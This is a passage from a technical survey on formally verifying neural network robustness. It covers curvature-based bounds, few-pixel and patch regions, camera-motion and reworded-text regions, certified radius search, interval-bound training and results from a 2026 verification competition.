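The second and third bounds are Taylor approximations plus a guaranteed limit on the error. The method takes the smallest of the three bounds. More local information helps most in small regions, where ε² and ε³ are tiny. If the slope at x₀ is much smaller than the steepest slope anywhere, the second bound is smaller than the first up to a radius of 2(L − ‖g‖₂)/L₁.

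The input regions in their experiments are boxes, so each term needs a conversion. The gradient term converts without loss, because the dual-norm formula gives its exact maximum over the box, ε‖g‖₁. The other terms use the covering ball of radius ε√n:

| Term | Euclidean ball | Box with equal sides | Extra factor for n = 6 | Extra factor for n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | Lε | Lε√n | 2.4 | 55 |
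| Curvature | ½λε² | ½λε²n | 6 | 3,072 |
| Remainder | ⅙L₂ε³ | ⅙L₂ε³n^(3/2) | 15 | 170,000 |

These factors are partly unavoidable, because the box is larger than the ball. In the quadratic maximum cut example with three connected points, the maximum was 3 over the unit ball and 8 over the box. The conversion gives 3 × 3 = 9, only slightly above the true value of 8. It can be much looser when the function curves in only a few directions. If f depends on a single input, the true curvature term over the box is ½λε², and the conversion overstates it by a factor of n.

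Entesari and Fazlyab note that Lipschitz constants measured in the infinity norm would give ℓ∞ versions of the bounds without this conversion. They convert because their techniques for estimating the constants are designed mainly for the Euclidean norm.

They tested the method on a quadrotor controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The task was to bound the positions and speeds that the quadrotor could reach in one second, over ten control steps. Their program splits the starting box until the bounds are within a chosen tolerance. They compared the full method with an earlier one that uses only gradient information:

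| Tolerance | Boxes, gradient only | Boxes, with curvature | Time, gradient only | Time, with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 908,000 | 119,700 | 320 s | 109 s |
| 0.001 | 1,613,000 | 434,800 | 555 s | 531 s |

Using curvature reduces the number of boxes in both cases, but each box takes longer to process, so the two methods take almost the same time at the stricter tolerance. Splitting can make up for a factor of 6 or 15, because halving every side of a box divides the curvature term by four and the remainder by eight. It cannot do this for images, because their boxes have too many sides to split.

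## Regions for few-pixel changes, camera motion and reworded text

A norm ball limits the size of a change, but size describes many realistic changes poorly. Dirt on a lens can alter a few pixels by any amount. Turning a camera by one degree can alter thousands of pixels by large amounts, but the scene limits which combinations of changes can occur. To verify a network against such changes, researchers either enclose the possible inputs in a box or use a region of another shape.

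### Few-pixel changes and the ℓ0 ball

If a specification fixes in advance which pixels may change, the region is still a box. The competition benchmark mentioned earlier uses such regions, ranging from one pixel to the whole image, to test VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues explain that a random seed selects the changeable pixels. Each proof therefore covers only changes to those pixels.

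A proof of robustness to any change of up to t pixels must cover the whole ℓ0 ball of radius t, clipped to valid images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe this region as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of t pixels. For a three-pixel image and t = 2, the pieces are three squares that cross at the original input. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, there are 306,936 pieces at t = 2 and about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ at t = 6.

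The ball is not convex. Turning only pixel 1 white or only pixel 2 white gives an image in the ball of radius 1, but the average of these two images has two changed pixels, so it lies outside the ball. The smallest box containing the ball includes every valid image, because each pixel can take any valid value somewhere in the ball. A useful classifier doesn't give every valid image the same label, so verification over that box would fail.

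### Bounding a linear function over few-pixel changes

Linear bound propagation only needs the lowest value of a linear function over the region. This value is the same for a set and for its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. A linear function's value at an average of two points is the average of its values at those points, so it can't be lower than both.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found an exact description of the hull. For pixel i, let rᵢ be the fraction of its available room that a change uses. A pixel with brightness 0.2 has 0.8 of room above and 0.2 below, so raising it to 0.6 and lowering it to 0.1 both give rᵢ = 0.5. The convex hull of the ℓ0 ball is the set of all valid images with

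r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ t.

Every image in the ball satisfies this condition, because at most t pixels change and each uses at most all of its room. Conversely, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that every corner of the region it defines lies in the ℓ0 ball, so the region is no larger than the hull. If the original image is uniformly mid-grey, the condition describes an ordinary ℓ1 ball of radius t/2. For other images, it describes an ℓ1-like polytope that extends further in some directions than in others. The hull is the part of this polytope inside the box of valid images.

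The verifier can easily compute the lowest value of a linear function over the hull. It works out how far each pixel alone could lower the function, then subtracts the t largest reductions from the value at the original image. For a colour image, it first adds up the reductions from each pixel's three channels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen credit two papers from 2020 with the same rule for greyscale images and extend it to colour and to other ranges of values.

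For a mid-grey image, the rule gives an ℓ0 bound of half the sum of the t largest absolute weights. This is half the ℓ∞ norm of the weights at t = 1, which has the same form as the bound for an ℓ1 ball, and half their ℓ1 norm at t = n, which has the same form as the bound for a box.

As an example, take three pixels with brightness (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) and the score margin

4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 1.9,

which equals 5 at the original image. Turning pixel 1 black lowers it by 3.6, turning pixel 2 white lowers it by 1.0, and turning pixel 3 black lowers it by 0.5. With t = 2, the possible regions give:

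| Region | Lowest margin | Where the margin is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 ball, or its convex hull | 5 − 3.6 − 1.0 = 0.4 | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| Box of all valid images | 5 − 3.6 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| ℓ1-like polytope without the box | 5 − 2 × 3.6 = −2.2 | (−0.9, 0.5, 0.5) |

Only the first bound proves robustness. A verifier that used the polytope alone would have to subtract t times the largest contribution, which is equivalent to applying both pixel changes to pixel 1. Pixel 1 would then have a brightness of −0.9, which is darker than black. The two bounds agree only when the t largest contributions are equal.

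In high dimensions, the polytope and the hull have almost the same volume. With 20 pixels and t = 2, the polytope is only about 0.002% larger. But the extra volume is in long spikes along the axes, and a linear function reaches its extremes at the tips of those spikes.

### Gains in verifying few-pixel changes

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their bounds to GPUPoly, a program that runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors. They first tested the bounds alone on ℓ0 balls of radius 1, using 100 images per network and excluding any that the network misclassified. They used a complete verifier to find the true number of robust balls.

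| Dataset | Network | Robust balls | Proved with the new bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, trained against attacks | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | Medium convolutional, trained against attacks | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 75 | 0 |
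| Fashion-MNIST | Medium convolutional, trained against attacks | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 61 | 0 |

Exact bounds for linear functions are therefore not enough, even when only one pixel changes. A likely reason is that the bounds on each hidden neuron must cover every possible position of that pixel at once, which loosens the enclosures around the ReLUs.

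The bounds are more useful inside CoVerD, a complete verifier for ℓ0 balls. CoVerD chooses sets of pixels so that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one set. With four pixels and t = 2, for example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} contain all six pairs. CoVerD then runs GPUPoly on each set and breaks up any set for which the proof fails, sometimes running GPUPoly about a million times. The original version lets all pixels in a set change together, which makes the region a box but requires proving more than necessary. With the new bounds, only t pixels in the set may change, so proofs succeed for larger sets and CoVerD needs fewer runs.

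On the hardest benchmark for each network, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on balls that both versions finished within minutes. The tests covered fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each ball had a five-hour limit on eight graphics processors, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

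Another experiment compared the bounds on random sets of up to 200 pixels. The new bounds always proved at least as many sets as the box. When t exceeded 4, using t times the largest contribution was worse than the box, even though the box has a far larger volume when the sets are large.

### Patches and occlusion

Stickers and dirt usually cover neighbouring pixels, which greatly reduces the number of pixel sets to check. A 5 × 5 patch has 576 possible positions on a 28 × 28 image, whereas there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 pixels anywhere. Each position gives a box in which only the 25 covered pixels vary. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) mentions an earlier defence that verifies every position separately and another, BagCert, that avoids listing them all. Both defences build classifiers that resist patches, and according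 to the paper, no earlier study had developed verification methods specifically for patch attacks.

A patch box lets every covered pixel vary independently, which suits a printed pattern that an attacker can design freely. A plain grey sticker instead gives all the pixels it covers the same value. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) calls these two cases non-uniform and uniform occlusion. In the uniform case, one unknown shade c determines all the covered pixels, so the region for a fixed position is a line segment however many pixels the sticker covers. The paper attributes much of the reduction in computational complexity to this restriction.

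### What a box loses when pixels change together

Camera motion also links pixels. Suppose a bright stripe, one pixel wide, stands on a black background, and a small camera movement shifts it from pixel 1 to pixel 2. If s is the completed fraction of the shift, the two brightness values are

x₁ = 1 − s and x₂ = s.

Each pixel takes every value from 0 to 1, so the smallest box containing the possible images is the whole unit square. But the possible images form only the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The box also contains (0, 0), where the stripe has vanished, and (1, 1), where it is twice as wide.

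Suppose the score margin for "stripe" is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. It equals 0.5 on every real image but falls to −0.5 at (0, 0). A complete verifier would correctly report that the network is not robust on the box, although no camera position produces the counterexample. Tighter bounds or more splitting cannot remove the counterexample, because the box itself contains it.

The MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition uses boxes of this kind. It comes from a dataset of indoor scenes. Each scene has a dense cloud of measured 3D points, from which a program can compute the view from any nearby camera position. The camera either moves along or turns about one axis. For each of the 5,376 entries in the image, the specification gives the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement. A change with one degree of freedom therefore becomes a box with up to 5,376 sides of non-zero length.

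The movements in this benchmark are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. Larger movements would widen the intervals wherever the picture contains an edge, and the box would include many more impossible images. A proof on the box is still valid for the camera motion if the intervals contain the pixel values at every position within the stated range.

### Boxes around reworded sentences

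Text has no brightness values to vary, so verifiers usually work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from words or sentences. The safeNLP benchmark uses Sentence-BERT to compute an embedding for each sentence. Two small classifiers then each sort the embeddings into a positive and a negative class. One classifier deals with users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, and the other with medical queries.

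The benchmark's developers changed characters and words in each positive sentence and used another language model, Vicuna, to reword the whole sentence. They then took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all these variants. The verifier has to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box as positive. The box's sides can differ in length, so it fits the variants more closely than a cube would.

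This box can be both too large and too small. It has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and most of them are unlikely to be the embedding of any sentence. It is also only guaranteed to contain the variants the developers generated, so a new rewording with the same meaning may fall outside it. A camera box with correct intervals can be too large but not too small. The safeNLP proofs start from the embeddings, so they cover the small classifiers but not Sentence-BERT.

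Ladner and Althoff describe a region that stays closer to the individual words. For each word, they take the convex hull of the embeddings of its synonyms. The input region contains every combination of one point from each hull. If a sentence has ten words with five options each, this region covers all 9,765,625 possible sentences but needs only 50 embeddings. Each hull preserves the dependencies between the coordinates of a word's embedding, which a box would discard. The region treats the words independently of each other, so it also covers combinations of synonyms that no one would write.

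Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that the few-pixel bounds also apply to reworded text if at most t words may change. Each word is treated as a pixel and its embedding coordinates as colour channels. The verifier puts a box around each word's possible replacements and adds the t largest word contributions. The method requires each word's embedding to be independent of the other words, which is true of older systems such as Word2Vec but not of sentence embeddings.

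Even an exact region of reworded sentences may contain real counterexamples. In tests by Ladner and Althoff, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) in 21% of cases. A proof could therefore fail because the region is loose or because the model is sensitive to wording.

### Describing the cause instead of the pixels

For the stripe, the verifier can treat s as the input instead of x₁ and x₂. An extra layer in front of the network computes the pixel values 1 − s and s, and the input region is the interval from 0 to 1. The margin is (1 − s) + s − 0.5. The terms in s cancel, so the bound is exactly 0.5. This method preserves the relationship between the pixels because both depend on the same variable, as with the shared variables of a zonotope.

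Real camera motion is harder, because a pixel's brightness is not a linear function of the camera angle. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for flat scenes, such as road signs and runways. A homography maps one view of a flat surface to another. For a given camera movement, it determines which point of the original image each new pixel comes from, and interpolation between neighbouring pixels gives the new pixel's brightness.

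The method then bounds each pixel above and below by a few linear functions of the camera parameters. It works in three steps:

1. Sample the pixel's brightness at several camera positions and fit a line just below the samples.
2. Bound how far the line could rise above the true brightness between the samples.
3. Lower the line by that amount, so that it is a valid lower bound everywhere. The upper bound works the same way.

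The second step uses a Lipschitz constant, here a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the brightness can change. If the gap is zero at two samples 0.1 degrees apart and can change by at most 0.2 per degree, the line can be too high by at most ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 between them. Closer samples reduce this error. The final bounds give each pixel a narrow band that follows the camera motion, though the pixels can still vary independently within their bands.

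Durand and colleagues adapted VENUS, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, to accept these bounds. They tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the percentage of cases that VENUS proved robust:

| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
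| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Movement along x, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Movement along y, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Movement along z, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

For traffic signs, 178 runs timed out, so the results don't show a counterexample in every case. The distances depend on assumptions about the camera, because a picture of a digit has no natural scale in metres. For yaw on MNIST, the share of cases proved robust fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°.

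In a more realistic test, Durand and colleagues examined a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. The method certified 16% of test images against camera movements of 10 cm and only 1% against rotations of 1°.

These proofs assume a mostly flat scene, a known lens and no objects that block the view as the camera moves. For a pure rotation such as yaw, the formula is also correct for scenes that aren't flat. The region still depends on how the software fills in pixels at the edge of the picture, where the turned camera would see beyond the original photograph. On CIFAR-10, with yaw of up to 2.5°, 34% of cases were robust when the missing pixels were black, and 42% when they repeated nearby image content.

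### Generative models as part of the network

When a change has no convenient formula, researchers can train a generative model that turns a short list of numbers, called latent variables, into an image. They connect the model's output to the classifier's input and verify the two as one network. The input region is then a set of allowed values for the latent variables.

The distribution-shift benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues uses a generative model that slants handwritten digits. The model takes an original image, which stays fixed, and latent variables that represent the change. A separate network predicts the average change for that image, and the region is a ball around this prediction in the latent space. The verifier has to prove that the digit classifier is correct on every image the generative model produces from this ball.

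Another benchmark joins an image generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the region effectively, but it must also compute bounds through the generator's layers, and errors there loosen the bounds on the controller.

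A proof for the combined network covers only images the generator produces from the latent region. Applying it to real images assumes that the generator can produce the result of every realistic change from some point in that region. If the generator never produces a certain kind of shadow, the proof doesn't cover that shadow. Tests on photographs can find such gaps but can't prove that there are none, because nobody has an exact definition of the set of realistic images. A generator may also produce unrealistic images, and one of these may be a counterexample that would never occur in practice.

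A latent radius is also harder to interpret. A radius of 0.1 has no unit, and the same distance may correspond to a slight slant in one latent direction and a severe one in another. Camera-motion limits are in degrees and metres, which engineers can compare with their equipment.

### Verifiers that accept extra constraints

A verifier can also keep the original inputs and add constraints that exclude impossible combinations. For the stripe, the constraint x₁ + x₂ = 1 removes every impossible image from the unit square. Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB specification format could not express linear constraints between inputs, but version 2.0 was designed to support them.

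Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN, uses such constraints to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. With one constraint, it finds the exact bound by adding a multiple of the constraint to the linear function, like the β term in the earlier splitting example. It handles several constraints one after another, which is fast on a graphics processor but gives looser bounds. The method cannot represent non-convex regions.

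*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2027, under review) focuses on the last step of linear bound propagation. It divides the region into polytopes and computes one linear bound for a box enclosing the region. It then solves a small linear program for each polytope to find the worst value of the bound there. The worst of these values is the exact extreme of the linear bound over the whole region. The bound is still valid for the entire box, so the enclosures around the neurons may be as loose as before.

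One test problem concerns the speed limit of a spacecraft approaching another. The allowed positions form an octagon with a small square around the dock removed, and the allowed velocities form another octagon. The hole makes the region non-convex, so Yarbrough and colleagues divide it into four polytopes. Proving the speed limit requires showing that a certain function stays below zero. For a diagonal side of the velocity octagon, maximising the linear bound over the enclosing box gives +23.1, at a corner outside the region. Maximising it over the region itself gives −0.82, which proves the property without any splitting.

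The other two problems involve neural controllers, one for a robot arm with four state variables and one for an epidemic model with eight. A second network in each problem supplies a Lyapunov function, which must decrease over time to show that the system settles at its target. This function is linear on each of several thousand polytopes, so the verifier can treat them separately. A tiny cube around the target is excluded, which makes some of these regions non-convex. For the epidemic model, with 2,710 regions, the results were:

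| Method | Hardware | Total branches | Most branches for one region | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-and-Verify on the whole domain | GPU | 127.3 million | Not applicable | 25,665 s |
| Clip-and-Verify, region by region | One CPU | 474,538 | 42,543 | 6,078 s |
| Clip-and-Verify with the Fit-LRP final step | One CPU | 366,869 | 38,125 | 5,791 s |
| Fit-LRP with simple branch and bound | One CPU | 38,356 | 909 | 4,178 s |

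Yarbrough and colleagues report their largest gains when comparing the last row with the first two. Fit-LRP needed 47 times fewer branches on the hardest region and was 6.1 times faster on one CPU than α,β-CROWN on a GPU. The time for the slowest region fell from 71 to 4.8 seconds. However, dividing the domain into regions already made Clip-and-Verify 4.2 times faster on a CPU than on the GPU.

The second and third rows differ only in the final step, so comparing them measures its effect more cleanly. The final step reduced the number of branches by 23% and the total time by about 5%. For the robot arm, the reductions were 45% and 9%. The benefit was much larger in a few difficult regions. In the robot arm's hardest region, which has 11 slanted sides and a very small safety margin, the final step reduced the number of branches from 36,372 to 1,890.

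These systems all have four to eight inputs. The linear programs run on CPUs, and Yarbrough and colleagues consider GPU support vital for larger systems. They also say that dividing a region into suitable polytopes is difficult. They did not test images, for which each linear program would have thousands of variables.

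## Choosing the radius: what can be certified and what it means

An ℓ∞ radius usually has no physical meaning, unlike an angle of camera rotation, so the application rarely dictates its value. Researchers either adopt a conventional radius or look for the largest one at which they can prove the network robust. This search is simple in principle because boxes around the same input are nested. For example, the box of radius 0.1 contains the box of radius 0.05. A proof at one radius therefore covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample remains valid at every larger one. ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls are nested too, with or without clipping.

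### Between the proof and the attack

Nesting means that each correctly classified input has a single threshold, its true robust radius. The network is robust at every radius below the threshold and at no radius above it. A proof gives a lower bound on the threshold, and a counterexample gives an upper bound. In the example network, where y must stay above 0.5 around the input (0.6, 0.4), different methods give these values:

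| Method | Radius | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.075 | Proof at every smaller radius |
| Linear bounds with equal slopes | 0.133 | Proof at every smaller radius |
| Exact computation | 0.15 | True robust radius |
| One test, at the point (0.6, 0.22) | 0.18 | Counterexample at this radius and every larger one |

The interval bound on y at radius ε is 0.8 − 4ε, which falls to 0.5 at ε = 0.075. The linear bound is 0.9 − 3ε once the second ReLU becomes unstable, and falls to 0.5 at ε = 0.133. Between ε = 0.133 and 0.15 the network is robust, but linear bounds can't prove it. A published certified radius therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

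A complete verifier can find the threshold by bisection. It keeps the largest radius it has proved and the smallest it has refuted, and tests the midpoint. Starting from 0 and 0.18, it would prove 0.09, prove 0.135, refute 0.1575 and prove 0.14625. Each query halves the range, so for an image, eight queries narrow the interval [0, 1] to a width of 1/256, slightly less than one step of the 8-bit scale.

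With an incomplete verifier, bisection finds roughly the largest radius the verifier can prove, which may be well below the true radius. Failing to prove a radius doesn't refute it, so only an attack or a complete method can give an upper bound on the true radius.

### Timeouts near the threshold

Bisection works well only if most queries get an answer, and the queries near the threshold are the slowest. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the threshold around ten handwritten digits in three small networks. They tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then approached the threshold from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query exceeded its one-hour limit. Of the 798 queries, 474 timed out. A timeout doesn't show whether the threshold is higher or lower, so the search ends with a band of undecided radii. Treating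 a timeout as a failed proof still gives a valid lower bound on the threshold.

Bosman and colleagues tested whether a solver could save time with a warm start, which reuses its work from a radius it had already settled. They wrote each query as a mixed-integer program in which changing ε alters only the limits on the inputs. Each node in the old search tree has a bound that is a linear function of the program's limits, so inserting the new limits gives a valid bound without solving that node again.

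The table compares queries solved from scratch with the same queries solved after a warm start from another radius:

| Network | Result at both radii | Queries | Mean time from scratch | Mean time with warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | Robust | 968 | 538 s | 16 s |
| mnist-net_256x2 | Robust | 648 | 730 s | 83 s |
| mnist-net_256x4 | Robust | 164 | 503 s | 21 s |
| mnist-net_256x2 | Not robust | 120 | 142 s | 731 s |

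Warm starts from a proof also settled 170 queries that had timed out when run from scratch, and warm starts from a counterexample settled another 21. But when both radii had counterexamples, the warm start made 116 of 120 queries slower. When both radii were robust, 67 queries ended in a solver error.

These savings of up to 97% may not carry over to leading verifiers. SYMPHONY, the solver in these tests, is a general-purpose program that nobody has compared with the best solvers for this task. It doesn't run attacks to find counterexamples, and the tests didn't use the bound propagation that modern verifiers rely on. Bosman and colleagues chose SYMPHONY because it is open source and supports warm starts directly, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

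Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, apply a similar search inside a single query. Their "verdict boundary" is a depth in the branch-and-bound tree, not a radius. At each step down a path, the verifier fixes the sign of one more ReLU, and the bound on the margin usually rises until it becomes positive. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every step. Their program, BMiner, fixes several ReLUs at once, estimates where the bound will turn positive from how fast it is rising, and finishes with a binary search.

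Nested boxes guarantee that bisection over radii works, but the bound can occasionally fall along a path because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes after each split. In tests by Ren and colleagues, 97% to 99% of paths had no falls in the bound for four networks, and 72% had none for a fifth. A fall doesn't affect soundness, because BMiner still requires a positive bound for every case.

On 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, the faster version of BMiner reduced the average time by 17.0% to 29.2% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower. It proved robustness in 373 cases, and α,β-CROWN did so in 364. BMiner should therefore reduce the average time per query in a radius search, but not the number of queries.

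### Radii chosen by convention or difficulty

Most studies skip the search and test every image at one radius or a few. The choice of radius can affect the results. The main experiments in the thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) use an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012, or about 3/255. The stated reasons are that it is larger than 1/255, the smallest radius in the literature, and close to the middle of the commonly used values.

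This radius gave opposite results on two datasets. For each dataset, König ran three GPU verifiers on 2,500 queries about ReLU networks. For handwritten digits, at least one verifier found a proof in 2,180 cases and a counterexample in 128. For CIFAR-10, the verifiers found 102 proofs and 2,262 counterexamples. The networks also differed, so the datasets alone may not explain the contrast. Still, a benchmark at this radius mostly tests how well verifiers find proofs on the digits and counterexamples on CIFAR-10.

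The radius can also change which tool looks most useful. König compared five CPU verifiers on the digit networks. At a radius of 0.012, Marabou solved 1,001 queries, only 20 of which no other tool solved, while the leading tool solved 1,799. Across nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou solved 784 queries that no other tool solved, the highest such count of the five, and at the largest radii it matched or beat the other tools. On CIFAR-10, the radius made little difference to the comparison.

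Competition organisers and benchmark developers sometimes choose problems for their difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of the vision transformer benchmark removed both images for which a strong attack found a counterexample and images that simple linear bounds could verify. The developers of a power-grid benchmark adjusted the perturbation size according to how easily a gradient attack succeeded. Such choices make a benchmark more informative about verifiers, but the share of problems that a tool proves then does not estimate the network's robustness on ordinary inputs.

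### Training a network that intervals can verify

Normal training rewards correct answers on the training images but doesn't penalise large weights of opposite sign whose effects nearly cancel, even though interval bounds count both effects in full. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but show that a network can adapt during training until the bounds become tight.

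The example network shows what such an adaptation could look like. On the square of radius 0.1, its output y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 2x₂, so another network could compute y = ReLU(2x₂) and give the same output everywhere in the square. The interval bounds on y are 0.4 to 1.2 for the original network and 0.6 to 1.0 for the alternative, so interval bounds prove that y stays above 0.5 only for the alternative.

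Training on interval bounds rewards this difference. If Lₜ is the lower bound on the correct class's score and Uᵢ the upper bound on the score of a wrong class i, the loss for one image is

ln(1 + the sum of exp(Uᵢ − Lₜ) over all wrong classes i).

The interval loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed with the worst scores the intervals allow instead of the actual ones. In the example, y − 0.5 can serve as the margin in a two-class problem. The ordinary loss at the original input is 0.554 for both networks, so normal training does not favor either. The interval loss is 0.744 for the original network and 0.644 for the alternative. Because the bounds come from simple operations on the weights, gradient descent can reduce the interval loss directly.

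The radius usually has to grow gradually during training, because an untrained network's bounds at the full radius may be so loose that the loss gives little useful guidance. *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced the SABR method, describes a schedule that starts with one full pass over the data at radius zero, then increases the radius to its final value over 80 more passes for CIFAR-10, or 20 for handwritten digits.

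Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds, the loosest in the earlier comparison, and obtained the best verified accuracy at the time on three standard datasets, ahead of methods with more sophisticated bounds. A training method needs bounds that the network can learn to tighten, and these need not be tight on an arbitrary network.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Training on a box over the full region is still strict, because the interval bounds are loose and the loss penalizes the network even for combinations of neuron values that no input produces. SABR is less strict because it propagates a smaller box, of radius τ. An attack first searches for an input x′ with high loss within distance ε − τ of the original. SABR then computes the interval loss for the box of radius τ around x′, which lies inside the full region because the two distances add up to at most ε.

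In the example network with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.02, an attack limited to distance 0.08 could find the point (0.6, 0.32), where y is 0.64. Interval bounds on the small box around this point give a lower bound of 0.56 on y, while interval bounds on the whole square give 0.4. The true minimum over the whole square is 0.6, so the small box gives a much better estimate of the worst case.

The training loss remains an estimate, because the attack may search the wrong part of the region and the small box leaves out most of it. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, call such training "unsound" for this reason, but report that it gives better standard and certified accuracy. "Unsound" applies only to the training loss. After training, a sound verifier still has to prove robustness over the full region, and *Certified Training* uses MN-BaB,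 a branch-and-bound verifier, for this. Training took about 7 hours for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card and two and a half days for TinyImageNet.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) combines attacks and interval bounds in a different way. One of its three methods, CC-IBP, computes each margin twice, once at an input found by an attack and once as a guaranteed lower bound over the full box. The loss then uses

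(1 − α) × (margin at the attacked input) + α × (lower bound on the margin),

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the method trains only against the attack, and at α = 1 only on the bounds. The attack in most of its experiments is a single gradient-sign step from a random starting point, so it adds little computation.

MTL-IBP, from the same paper, averages the two losses instead of the two margins. Suppose there are two classes, α is 0.1, the margin at the attacked input is 2 and the lower bound on the margin is −4. CC-IBP combines these into a margin of 1.4, which gives a loss of 0.22. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.52, mostly from the lower bound. At the same α, MTL-IBP penalises a very poor bound more heavily.

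### Six networks from the 2026 competition

One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and "wide" means a version with wider layers. The benchmark's developer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results in the first three columns of figures, and the last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy:

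| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
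| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

When verification times out on an image, the image may or may not be robust, so the true share of robust images lies between the certified accuracy and the last column. At 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide version's. The wide version could still be more robust, because its range, from 60.28% to 74.61%, contains the ordinary version's. The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, so the table doesn't show which network in any pair is more robust.

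Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers CNN-7's standard accuracy by about 26 points and its certified accuracy by about 31 points. This comparison is between two networks, each trained and tested at its own radius, so it doesn't show how one network's certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. Because the smaller perturbation set lies inside the larger one, the network trained at 8/255 must also be robust at 2/255 on at least 35.49% of the images. This nesting gives no useful lower bound for the network trained at 2/255 when it is tested at 8/255.

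For CNN-7, the number of timeouts drops from 658 at 2/255 to 134 at 8/255, and for the wide version from 1,433 to 132, even though a larger box gives a verifier more to prove. This is partly because fewer images need a proof. The 8/255 version of CNN-7 misclassifies 43% of the test images, and for each of these the original image is already a counterexample.

The smaller number of images only partly explains the drop in timeouts at 8/255, because the timeout rate also fell. Of the images that α,β-CROWN either certified or failed to settle, 9.1% timed out for CNN-7 at 2/255 and 3.6% at 8/255. For the wide version, the figures are 19.2% and 3.7%. Training for a larger radius may have produced networks that are easier to bound. Counterexamples may also be easier to find in the larger boxes, which would remove difficult images from the comparison. These effects can't be separated using the table,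 but testing all four CIFAR-10 networks at both radii would help, as would counting their unstable neurons.

The verifier also still limits what researchers can certify on these networks. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and according to the benchmark's description, better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. The competition used only 60 of these queries, ten per network. The developer deliberately included many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to resolve three in every ten within the 1,000-second limit.

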